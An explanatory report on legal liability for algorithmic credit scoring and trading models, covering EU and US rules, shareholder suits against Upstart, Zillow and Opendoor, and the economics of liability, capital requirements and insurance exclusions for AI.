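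In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Credit bureaus had argued for years that they only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after seeing her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the bureau would not have to.

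A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what firms must explain to customers. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she had a right to an understandable account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data. A formula alone would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. A firm that claims a trade secret has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

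These rights matter most after market conditions change. Suppose a lender's outdated model refuses people in an industry that has since recovered. Applicants may learn this from the explanation, and a reviewer can correct the individual case. Damages are harder to get, because the GDPR requires the person to show actual harm as well as a breach. Someone who borrowed €10,000 elsewhere at 12% instead of 8% could show about €400 a year in extra interest, if the first lender would have approved the loan without the breach.

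The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, goes further than the GDPR for consumer loans of up to €100,000. Whenever the lender's check on ability to repay involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can obtain an explanation from a person, give their own view and ask for a review of the decision. The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by machine, so a lender could avoid it by having an employee take a real part in the decision, but the directive's rights apply even then. Lenders may lend only if the check indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, and they may not use social network data in the check. Directives bind lenders only through national laws, so the details and penalties vary by country.

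The EU's AI Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. Their makers will have to manage risks, use representative data, keep records and design the systems to stay accurate. Lenders will have to monitor the systems and assign trained people to oversee them. Lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The act gives a refused applicant a right to an explanation but no right to compensation. It doesn't list trading systems or models that score companies as high-risk.

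### Borrowers in the United States

American law requires a lender that refuses an application to send the applicant an adverse-action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender generally has 30 days to send it and must give the specific main reasons for the refusal. These must be the factors the lender actually used, and telling applicants only that their score was too low isn't enough. The rule has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

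Adjusting a credit model for new market conditions makes it harder to give applicants accurate reasons for a denial. If a lender raises the predicted default rate for restaurant workers and this pushes an applicant over the risk limit, the applicant's job is a main reason for the denial, and a notice that mentions only a short credit history is wrong. A lender that makes such an adjustment therefore has to update its notices the same day. An applicant can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

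The same overlay could have a disparate impact, meaning that a rule neutral on its face harms a protected group more than others. If restaurant workers in a lender's area are mostly Hispanic, approvals will fall further for Hispanic applicants than for others. Under the traditional test, the lender has to show that the overlay serves a legitimate business need, and it can still lose if a less harmful method would have served that need.

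The federal government has moved away from this test. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the test from Regulation B. The bureau can change its regulation but not the statute, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute allows disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

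States can also act. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general had alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stay open for five years, so in 2031 a court or a later administration could still examine a decision made today. A national lender has good reason to keep testing for disparate impact and to record why it chose each model.

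### Claims against whoever made the software

The new EU product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. But it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even in part. According to its preamble, "pure economic loss" does not by itself trigger liability. A customer whose savings are lost by a faulty trading program therefore has no claim under the directive for that loss, though they may have one if the program corrupts their family photographs.

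The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI liability directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the system's output. It could have covered financial losses wherever national law compensates them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a person who loses money through somebody else's AI has to rely on national law.

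In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes legal statements on new technology, examined liability for unintended harm. It concluded that English common law is flexible enough to deal with AI, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). But English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness unless the defendant took on responsibility to the person who lost money, as a paid adviser does. A software maker with no direct dealings with the investor generally hasn't taken on that responsibility.

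Causation is another obstacle. A claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's fault, which is hard if nobody can reconstruct why a system acted as it did. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports a suggestion that courts might approach causation differently in such cases. It also points to an existing rule that, when there are several wrongdoers, one who materially contributed to the harm can be liable even if their fault alone would not have caused it. That rule might help a claimant if a data vendor sent wrong prices and the fund had also switched off its checks.

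Between businesses, the contract usually determines who bears the loss. Suppose the lender whose extra defaults cost $2.1 million had bought its model for $150,000 a year from a vendor that limits its liability to one year's fees. Even if the lender proved that the vendor never tested the model in a downturn, it would recover about 7% of the loss. Before signing, a lender can ask for a higher limit or for the right to see the vendor's test results for each regime.

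## Telling investors what a model can do

Clients and borrowers can sue over how a firm treated them. Shareholders of a listed company have a narrower claim under American law. They have to show that the company misled them about its model and that they lost money when the truth came out; the model's failure alone is not enough. Since 2021, shareholders have brought such claims against Upstart, an online lender, and against Zillow and Opendoor, which used algorithms to buy homes.

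### What shareholders have to prove

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a fact if that makes a statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

The trial judge in the Zillow case listed six elements of a claim, in an order that the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, later upheld:

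| Element | What shareholders have to show | What the model's failure proves by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | The company said something false or misleading about a material fact | Nothing, unless the company had made claims about the model |
| Knowledge | Executives knew this or were reckless about it | Very little |
| Connection | The statement was connected with buying or selling the shares | Nothing, but this is usually easy to show |
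| Reliance | Investors relied on the statement | Nothing |
| Loss | Investors lost money | Often all of it, if the share price fell |
| Cause of the loss | The price fell because the truth came out | Part of it, since shares also fall for other reasons |

A company does not have to volunteer everything it knows about its model. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case against Macquarie Infrastructure, that silence alone does not violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. But a lender that tells investors its model has stayed accurate while interest rates rose must also tell them if its newest loans are defaulting at twice the predicted rate.

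Knowledge, which lawyers call scienter, is usually the hardest element to prove. A 1995 law requires shareholders to present facts that point to it before they can demand the company's internal documents. Those facts must make dishonesty or recklessness at least as likely as an innocent explanation. Suppose a lender's monitoring reports show in June that defaults are far above the predictions, and the chief executive praises the model's accuracy in August. The reports would be strong evidence against the company if the chief executive had read them. The claim would probably fail if nobody had noticed the error despite reasonable checks.

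The 1995 law also protects forecasts, such as expected revenue, if the company labels them as forecasts and gives specific warnings about what could go wrong. This protection, called the safe harbor, doesn't cover claims about the present, such as how accurate a model is now. The two can be hard to tell apart. DocuSign, which sells electronic-signature software, faced a suit over statements about whether its pandemic growth would last. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit because the safe harbor did not protect all of the statements, as Shearman's *Northern District Of California Denies Motion To Dismiss Putative Class Action* (2023) reports.

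Few shareholders read what a company says about its model, but under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts can presume that they relied on it. In an efficient market the share price reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price relies indirectly on the company's public statements. Jeremy Jaeger, who leads the suit against Zillow, testified that he did not care how its home-valuation algorithm worked, and the judge still let him represent the other shareholders. A company can defeat the presumption by proving that its statement did not affect the price.

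The last two elements limit how much shareholders can recover. Suppose a lender's shares trade at $50 but would trade at $44 if investors knew how badly its model was doing. An investor buys 100 shares. The lender discloses the model's results on a day when similar lenders fall by 6%, and its share price drops to $41. The investor has lost $900, but about $300 of that came from the general fall, so the claim is worth roughly $600. An investor who sold at $50 the day before the disclosure has no claim.

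### Upstart's model and rising interest rates

Upstart's model estimates credit risk for banks and credit unions, and outside investors buy many of the loans. Its business therefore depends on interest rates as well as defaults. If loan buyers wanted an 8% return last year, after losses from defaults, and want 11% now, loans priced to return 8% will not sell at face value. Upstart then has to charge borrowers more, which drives some of them away, or keep the loans.

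In May 2022 Upstart reported that it was holding more loans. Its shares fell 56% the next day, from $77.13 to $33.61, according to a complaint by Rosen Law Firm (2022), which represents shareholders. The shareholders alleged that Upstart's model could not adequately account for interest rates and other economic conditions, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a database of such suits. They also alleged that the company had not disclosed that it would probably have to fund loans itself. The original plaintiff withdrew in July 2022, and the claims continue in a suit filed in Ohio the same day.

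Upstart asked the court to dismiss the case, and in September 2023 Judge Algenon Marbley allowed some of the claims to go ahead and rejected others. Statements that the model was "magical" and would "shine" in risky periods were puffery, or optimistic sales talk, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2023). But shareholders could sue over the statement that the model could approve more loans than traditional systems, at lower interest rates, during such periods. Anyone with the data can check that statement by comparing approval rates and interest rates. The judge did not decide whether it was true, because at this stage a court assumes that the shareholders' factual allegations are true.

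Marbley also dismissed the claims against Third Point, an investment firm that had owned about 20% of Upstart. Mundiya, Hussein and colleagues, who represented Third Point, explain in *A Win for Investment Funds and Sponsors* (2023) that the firm had not made the statements, even though one of its employees sat on Upstart's board and approved its filings. Its 20% stake and one of eight board seats also did not give it control of Upstart. The lawyers say shareholders sought more than $2.2 billion in damages.

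The suit is still open, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in Upstart's annual report of February 2026. In August 2024 the judge refused to reconsider his ruling, and in March 2025 he let the shareholders sue as a class. In September 2025 he allowed a new version of the complaint that names Third Point again, and Third Point has asked him to dismiss it. Upstart calls the remaining claims "without merit" and says it can't estimate what they might cost. Its directors and officers also face seven suits by shareholders acting on the company's behalf. The courts have combined these in part and paused them.

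Shareholders also allege that insiders sold $2.7 billion of shares, according to Law360's *Crain v. Upstart Holdings, Inc. et al* (2022). Large sales before bad news can be evidence that the sellers knew what was coming, though founders and early investors often sell after a company goes public. Rising interest rates would hurt a platform like this even if its executives had described the model perfectly, so the 56% fall does not prove that they misled investors.

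### Model 22 and the opposite error

Upstart launched Model 22, a new version of its model, in May 2025. In August its executives credited the model with much of the company's growth. Paul Gu, its technology chief, said Model 22 had widened Upstart's accuracy advantage over a textbook credit model by 17 percentage points. The company raised its revenue forecast for the year from $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion.

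On 4 November the company said that Model 22 had overreacted to economic signals and approved too few borrowers. Third-quarter revenue was $277 million, only 1% below the company's forecast of $280 million, but its fourth-quarter forecast of $288 million was 5% below what analysts expected. The shares fell 9.71% the next day, to $41.75. These figures come from Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*, which an investor, Anthony Dunn, filed in California on 7 April 2026.

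The technical problem resembles that of a lender who corrects in full for an error that may not last. Upstart's own index of how the economy is affecting borrowers rose in July and August 2025. Model 22 responded by refusing more people, charging more and offering smaller loans, according to Levi & Korsinsky's *UPST Investor Alert* (2026), a notice from a law firm that represents shareholders. The share of enquiries that led to a loan fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. According to another notice from shareholder lawyers, SueWallSt's *UPST Investor Alert* (2026), Gu told investors in November that the model could be "a little overly responsive to the latest changes" and that its measurements always contained some error. He said the error had to fall by about half to prevent similar swings.

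The suit alleges that the company hid this tendency and that the tendency made its forecast unreliable. No court has ruled on the allegations. The shareholders will rely on Gu's remark that the company had been "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative earlier in the quarter. The remark shows that the executives knew they had set the model cautiously, but a prudent lender might do the same. It doesn't show that they knew in August that the model was overreacting or that the forecast could not be met.

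The safe harbor may protect the revenue forecast, but probably not Gu's description of the model's accuracy. That description may have been true, because a model can rank borrowers better than a textbook score and still be badly calibrated. The shareholders have to show that investors took it to cover how the model reacts to the economy as well. Three executives sold about $15 million of shares in total during the period, far less than the sales in the earlier suit.

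Shareholders allege in the 2022 suit that the model responded too little to the economy, and in the 2026 suit that it responded too much. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about lawsuits against company directors, expresses surprise that a lender's trouble came from excessive caution. One reason is that Upstart earns most of its money from fees on new loans. An overcautious model reduces those fees within weeks, while the defaults from a lenient one take months to appear. Investors in such a platform may therefore find out sooner that a model is too cautious than that it is too lenient.

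### Zillow and the prices people added to the algorithm

Zillow, which runs property websites, began buying homes for cash in 2018 to renovate and resell them. It told investors that its pricing algorithms gave it an advantage. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing the business and cutting a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the homes it had bought in the third quarter by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on fourth-quarter purchases, according to Hagens Berman, the shareholders' law firm. Zillow said it could not predict future home prices accurately enough for the business to be safe.

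Jaeger attributes Zillow's trouble to management decisions, although it looks like a model failing when the market changed. He alleges that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup", a program in which managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's offers. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter, and Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand. He also alleges that Zillow cut what it paid renovation contractors, who then turned down work, so unsold homes piled up.

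The two accounts imply different errors. If the algorithm values a house at $400,000 and managers add 7%, Zillow pays $428,000 and loses $28,000 before costs, even if the algorithm was right. If managers add nothing and the house resells for $372,000, Zillow loses the same amount because the forecast was wrong. In November Zillow disclosed that it had overpaid by 5–7% on average, which Jaeger points out is close to the size of the additions. That fits his account but does not prove it, because a forecasting error could be the same size. A company that records the algorithm's price, the final offer and the resale price for every home can separate the two causes.

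### The argument that disclosures must match

Zillow's main defence was that its later announcements did not correct its earlier statements, which concerned improvements to its models. When it paused purchases in October, it blamed a shortage of labour and supplies. It did not reveal the managers' additions until 9 and 17 November, after the period the suit covers, so it argued that earlier falls in its share price could not reflect the truth about them.

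The argument rests on a 2021 Supreme Court decision about Goldman Sachs. Shareholders often claim that a false statement kept a share price from falling, and they use the later fall to measure the statement's effect. The Court warned that this reasoning weakens when the statement is general and the later news is specific. If a company says it has faith in its business and then reports poor quarterly earnings, the fall after the earnings report is weak evidence that the earlier remark had kept the price up. Without some such limit, shareholders could use any optimistic statement to recover losses caused by bad news.

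A company rarely announces that an earlier statement was false. If the law required later news to match the earlier statement exactly, a company could avoid liability by revealing only the consequences, such as losses or unsold homes. Zillow had reported progress in strengthening its pricing models, and a few months later it closed the business because it could not forecast prices. The Ninth Circuit held that these statements matched closely enough, since the later news only had to reveal facts that made some part of the earlier statements false or misleading.

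KeyBanc, an investment bank, had reported that many of Zillow's homes were on sale for less than they had cost. Zillow also argued that this report contained only public information, but the judges replied that few people had discussed these prices before the report came out. Zillow's expert had found a statistically significant share price reaction on 1 and 2 November but offered no other reason for it.

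Zillow then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, with support from former SEC officials, the Chamber of Commerce and other groups. The Court refused on 5 October 2026, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). A refusal does not mean the Court agrees with the ruling. The appeals court had marked its decision as non-precedential, so judges in other cases do not have to follow it.

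The courts have settled only that the suit can proceed as a class action. The class covers people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. The trial judge had paused the case in November 2024 during the appeal. The shareholders still have to prove that the statements were false, that executives knew this or were reckless, and how much of the fall in the share price was caused by the truth coming out. On the cause of the fall, Zillow can reuse much of the same evidence, including the other reasons analysts gave for it.

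### Opendoor's settlement

Opendoor, a competitor, settled a similar suit for $39 million. Its investors alleged that its pricing algorithm could not adjust to changing house prices, although the company had claimed it could. A federal judge in Arizona gave the settlement final approval in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). The lawyers received $9.75 million in fees and almost $503,000 for expenses, which leaves about $28.7 million for investors before distribution costs. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the company had misled anyone.

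The settlement covers people whose shares trace back to the documents for Opendoor's 2020 merger with a listed shell company or its 2021 share offering. Such tracing is typical of claims under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements in share offering documents. Investors suing under Section 11 do not have to prove that the company knew a statement was false, and they usually do not have to prove that they relied on it. A company can therefore be liable for an honest mistake about its model in an offering document, though it would probably not be liable for the same mistake on an earnings call.

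In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint with Leave to Amend*, a judge in the Northern District of California dismissed a shareholder suit against the lender Affirm, but let the shareholders amend their complaint. The suit covered November 2021 to February 2023.

### What a careful statement contains

A careful statement about a model tells investors when the company tested it, which conditions the tests left out, what weaknesses the company knows about, and when it will next update the model. A lender might write:

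| Part | Vague wording | Careful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tested period | Our model outperforms traditional credit scores | On loans made in 2023, the model's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for a traditional score |
| Conditions not covered | Our model adapts to the economy | We have not tested the model on any year with unemployment above 5% |
| Known weaknesses | Results may vary | When our economic index rises, the model refuses more applicants, and last quarter it refused about a tenth too many |
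| Next update | We constantly improve our models | We will recalibrate the model in March and report the effect on approvals in May |

The figures in the careful column have to come from out-of-time tests, and they should cover calibration as well as ranking. If staff adjust the model's output, the statement should include the size of the adjustment, because the results no longer come from the model alone. It should also define its measures and give the new definition when one changes. Starting in the fourth quarter of 2025, Upstart changed how it calculates its conversion rate and restated earlier figures, according to its results for that year. Without the new definition, an investor who compares a new figure with one from an old press release would mistake the effect of the new method for a real change in the rate.

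Specific claims carry more legal risk than vague ones because they are easier to prove false. Marbley's ruling excused Upstart's use of "magical" but not its claim about approvals and interest rates, and the Goldman decision also favours general statements. These rulings may encourage companies to praise their models in vague terms, but vague warnings give little protection when results disappoint, since the safe harbor requires meaningful ones. Disclosing specific limits also makes it harder for shareholders to argue that the company hid a weakness.

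A warning must also distinguish what might happen from what has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as a possibility when it had already occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding it. A lender that warns its model "may" overreact in a downturn could face a similar suit if the model is already overreacting.

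Upstart's filings contain both general and specific warnings. In its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), the company lists its ability to adjust its models to changing economic conditions in good time among many things that could turn out differently than expected. That warning applies to any lender at any time. The company also identifies the groups of personal loans that it expects to fall short of their target returns: those made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and in the fourth quarter of 2024. Investors can check this forecast against later results. Upstart filed the amended report only to correct a year in the sentence identifying these loans, from 2025 to 2024.

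An accurate statement about a model goes out of date as the economy changes. American companies have no general duty to update a statement that was true when they made it, but executives tend to repeat claims every quarter, and each repetition is a new statement. Before each earnings call, someone should check every claim about the model against the latest monitoring reports and remove or qualify any that the reports no longer support.

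## Deciding how much to spend on robustness under different liability rules

A firm's incentive to spend on making its system robust depends on how much of a future loss it expects to bear. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a standard, usually what a reasonable firm would have done. With no liability, it pays nothing. A contract can often replace these rules with an agreed split of the loss.

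Take a manager who trades clients' money with an automated strategy. Each year there is a 10% chance of a regime change that would cost the clients $50 million. A more robust system would cost the manager $2 million a year more and cut that loss to $10 million. The expected loss falls from $5 million a year to $1 million, so the system saves $4 million a year for a cost of $2 million, and it is worth having. The manager, though, compares the cost only with its own share of the saving. If it cares only about average cost, it buys the system when

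chance of a regime change × (what it would pay without the system − what it would pay with it) > $2 million

The table applies this to several rules.

| Situation | Manager pays in a regime change, without and with the system | Manager's yearly saving at a 10% chance | Chance above which it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and it can pay | $50 million, $10 million | $4.0 million | 5% |
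| The contract leaves 70% of losses with clients | $15 million, $3 million | $1.2 million | 16.7% |
| Strict liability, but it has only $15 million | $15 million, $10 million | $0.5 million | 40% |
| Negligence, the court can check its testing, and it can pay | $50 million, nothing | $5.0 million | 4% |
| Negligence, the court can check, but it has only $15 million | $15 million, nothing | $1.5 million | 13.3% |
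| Negligence, the court can't check, and clients win 30% of cases | $15 million, $3 million on average | $1.2 million | 16.7% |
| No liability, and only strangers lose | Nothing, nothing | Nothing | Never |

At a 10% chance, the manager buys the system in only two of the seven situations.

Even under the contract that leaves 70% of losses with clients, the manager could still install the system. It would save those clients $2.8 million a year, so the manager could raise its fees by $2.4 million and leave both sides better off. Shavell's textbook, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, treats firms whose victims are customers separately from firms whose victims are strangers, and the difference matters mainly because customers can make this kind of bargain. To do so, clients must be able to tell a robust system from an ordinary one, and most can't. When many similar funds sell at once, the other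 investors who lose money have no contract with any of the funds, so they can't bargain for more robust systems.

A claim that nobody brings has the same effect as one the contract excludes. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, treat defendants who never reach court and defendants who can't pay as two separate ways for liability to fail. If only 40% of clients sued, the system would save the manager only $1.6 million under strict liability, so the manager would not buy it.

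### Firms too poor to pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything a court orders. The standard analysis is Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, starts with a firm that spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing a loss ℓ. The best level of care minimises

x + p(x) · ℓ

A firm with assets y smaller than ℓ treats the accident as if it cost only y. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x) · y, so it takes less care than it would if it had to pay in full. It also takes up activities that it would otherwise avoid. One of Shavell's examples is an electric company that has only $100 million to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

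In the trading example, care reduces the size of the loss but not its probability, but the same logic applies. Under strict liability, the manager needs at least $30 million in assets before the system pays for itself, enough to cover the system's $20 million cost and the $10 million it would still owe. Under negligence it needs only $20 million, so a manager with $25 million buys the system under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proved the general result, which holds because enough care removes the liability altogether under negligence but only makes it smaller or less likely under strict liability.

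Under negligence, a firm may keep running a strategy that costs more than it earns, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the strategy earns $2.5 million a year before the cost of the robust system and any losses, and those losses fall on strangers. The robust system and the remaining losses together cost $3 million a year, so the strategy isn't worth running. Under strict liability the firm would have to pay the whole $3 million, so it drops the strategy. Under negligence a careful firm pays only $2 million, so it keeps $500,000 and continues, while strangers bear the other $1 million.

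In some models, a poor firm spends too much on care because money it has already spent can't go to its victims. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, this can't happen when care reduces only the size of the harm, as it does here.

### What a court can check

The advantage of a negligence rule depends on whether the court can recognise careful work. If a judge can read dated test results for each regime and see that the firm acted on them, the manager who bought the system owes nothing. If the judge can't interpret the tests, the verdict may depend little on what the firm did. In the table, clients then win 30% of cases against careful and careless managers alike, so the manager behaves as if a contract made it bear 30% of every loss.

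Courts can make some mistakes and still give the manager enough reason to buy the system. If clients won 60% of cases against managers without the system and 10% of cases against managers with it, the manager would buy it because it would save 0.1 × (0.6 × $50 million − 0.1 × $10 million), or $2.9 million a year.

A more common danger is probably that a court can check documents but not their quality. Suppose a consultant charges $200,000 a year for an impressive validation report that changes nothing in the system but leaves clients only a 10% chance of winning. The manager's yearly cost is then $200,000 plus an expected $500,000 in damages. That $700,000 total is much less than the $2 million for real protection, so the rule encourages the manager to buy the report instead. An out-of-time test that an outsider can rerun from the firm's own data is harder to fake than a report.

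### A bad forecast undoes every rule

These results assume that the manager knows the chance is 10%. If it believes the chance is 3%, it expects the system to save $1.2 million a year when it bears the full loss, and $1.5 million under a perfectly informed negligence rule. Neither figure covers the system's cost, so this manager would not buy it under any rule in the table. Raising damages helps only if the firm can pay them.

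A manager can make this mistake in good faith. When the true chance is 10% a year, 35% of ten-year histories contain no regime change, and a manager who fits a model to one of them will probably choose a number far too low. A manager can also overestimate the chance. Just after a crisis, managers might put it at 20%, and then even one who bears only 30% of losses would buy the system. If the true chance were 3%, that purchase would waste money, because the system would save all parties combined only $1.2 million a year.

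The manager only needs to judge whether the chance is above the 5% break-even, which is easier than forecasting it exactly. Ten calm years are weak evidence that it is lower, because a firm facing a chance of exactly 5% a year would see ten calm years 60% of the time. A manager who can't rule out 5%, and who bears the whole loss, should lean towards buying.

Negligence law adds a complication because the judge decides after the regime change has happened. The change then looks more predictable than it did beforehand, and the judge may set a standard based on a higher probability than any firm would have used. Firms that expect this have some reason to spend more on robustness, but a firm that sees a 3% chance of ever reaching court will also discount the stricter standard.

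### Yadav's case against all three standards

Vanderbilt law professor Yesha Yadav argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent, negligence and strict liability all fit algorithmic markets badly. She notes that fast trading programs follow instructions their designers wrote before the market opened. Those instructions rest on guesses about how other traders will behave, so some errors are unavoidable. Because markets are connected and many programs react alike, a small error can cause more harm than the firm behind it could pay for.

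A liability rule based on intent works for familiar schemes, and electronic records make spoofing easier to prove than back-room deals once were. The rule works poorly when disrupting the market is the cheapest way to do something legitimate. For example, a market-making program may send and cancel huge numbers of orders just to get a good place in the queue. Regulators seldom punish this because it is so common, which gives traders who want to disrupt the market a reason to use common methods.

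Yadav thinks negligence liability fails whether the standard of care is lenient or demanding. A lenient standard lets firms trade on news first and check it afterwards. Under a demanding one, careful firms still make small errors that spread, and regulators with limited staff pursue only the worst of the many breaches. Firms that have paid for expensive precautions may also take more risk to recover the cost.

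Strict liability has the opposite weakness, in Yadav's view. A toy maker that knows 5% of its toys are defective can set money aside, but a trading firm can't estimate its errors that way. And if even a modest error could bankrupt the firm, it has little reason to avoid larger risks. Sharing the blame among firms is also difficult. When a faulty Goldman Sachs program bought about 800,000 options contracts in 17 minutes, other traders' programs kept trading with it. If they had stopped, the market might have lost the traders it relied on.

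The argument about going for broke is the strongest, but it depends on how much capital the manager has. It applies to the manager with $15 million. A manager with $40 million buys the robust system under strict liability, because most of the extra loss would be its own. Strict liability also doesn't require a firm to foresee each error, only to have a reasonable idea of the errors' average cost. Yadav is right that this average is hard to know, and the effect of a naive forecast supports the point. However, some of the worst errors were well within the firm's control. Knight Capital could have stopped its faulty router by linking an existing limit to its orders.

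The claim that precautions encourage risk-taking is weaker. Money the firm has already spent on them doesn't change which further trades are profitable, so a financially healthy firm has no new reason to gamble, though one close to failure might.

Other scholars would fix the liability standards. Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, would judge trading by its effect on the market instead of the trader's intent, much as the EU's rules already do for fines. *Algorithms Acting Badly* would hold corporations liable for the algorithms they design and run, which avoids the question of whether a program can act or intend anything. Both proposals make it easier to find a defendant, but they don't make the defendant better able to pay damages.

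Yadav proposes making exchanges strictly liable for losses that a trading firm causes and can't pay, and having them pool their resources in a shared fund. Suppose the $50 million loss falls on other traders, and the firm responsible has $15 million. The exchange would owe the other $35 million. With the robust system, the loss would be $10 million, which the firm could pay itself, so the exchange would owe nothing. The system would therefore save the exchange an expected $3.5 million a year. The exchange could charge the firm that much more until it installed the system, and the firm would then buy it.

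An exchange also sees trades sooner than any court and can halt them. But it earns fees from its busiest traders, so it may hesitate to discipline them. Yadav hopes liability would overcome this conflict, and accepts that exchanges would pass the cost on in higher fees. The proposal would not help with lending, where no exchange monitors transactions.

### Capital requirements and direct rules

A regulator can address the problem of poor firms by requiring them to hold more capital. In the example, $30 million is enough to make strict liability work. A requirement of $50 million, the full size of the possible loss, would shut out a manager with $35 million who would have bought the system anyway. Shavell raises this objection using the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but cost only $100,000 on average. Shavell (2005) later models minimum asset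 requirements for people who could cause more harm than they can pay for.

Capital helps only if the firm also faces liability and has a sensible forecast. A manager who believes the chance is 3% skips the system however much capital the firm holds. A direct rule, such as a duty to test the system on a past crisis and cap positions accordingly, works whatever the firm believes or owns, but it depends on the regulator knowing which tests matter. The firm can also still run too many risky strategies, because it doesn't pay for the losses that remain after it obeys the rule.

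### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Insurance could also solve the problem of firms too poor to pay for the losses they cause, but those firms have little reason to buy it. Actuarially fair insurance against the whole $50 million loss would cost $5 million a year. Without insurance, the manager with $15 million would lose only $1.5 million a year on average, so $3.5 million of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on other people.

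If the law made insurance compulsory, the result would depend on whether the insurer could check the system. An insurer that could check would charge $5 million without the system and $1 million with it, so the manager would buy it to save $4 million. The manager also wouldn't need its own forecast, because the premium would already reflect the insurer's estimate. An insurer that couldn't check would charge the same either way, so the manager would gain nothing from the system, not even the $0.5 million it would have saved with no insurance. Shavell proved that when insurers can't check, compulsory full cover can lead firms to take less care than they would without it.

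Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often price AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are, and calls this a de facto audit. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. That limit is enough for the example, if the simulation includes a change of regime. An insurer that simulates only calm years would repeat the manager's mistake.

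Other insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary business policies, and the exclusions differ in ways that matter to a trading or lending firm. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published optional general liability forms that exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers trained models able to "create content or responses". These forms should matter little to trading and lending firms, because a default score hardly fits that definition and a trading loss is not among the excluded harms. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that by July insurers were increasingly asking state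 regulators for permission to use the forms, but nobody could yet tell how widely they would use them.

An AI exclusion from the insurer Berkley is far more important for finance. It applies to directors' and officers' cover, which pays for shareholder suits, and to errors and omissions cover, which pays for clients' claims of bad professional work. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) quotes its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This definition fits most credit and trading models. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* adds that the exclusion extends to alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", so a fund might lose cover for claims over a vendor's model. The same article quotes a narrower exclusion from Hamilton Select, which is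 limited to generative AI, so it would apply to a language-model agent but not to an ordinary scorecard.

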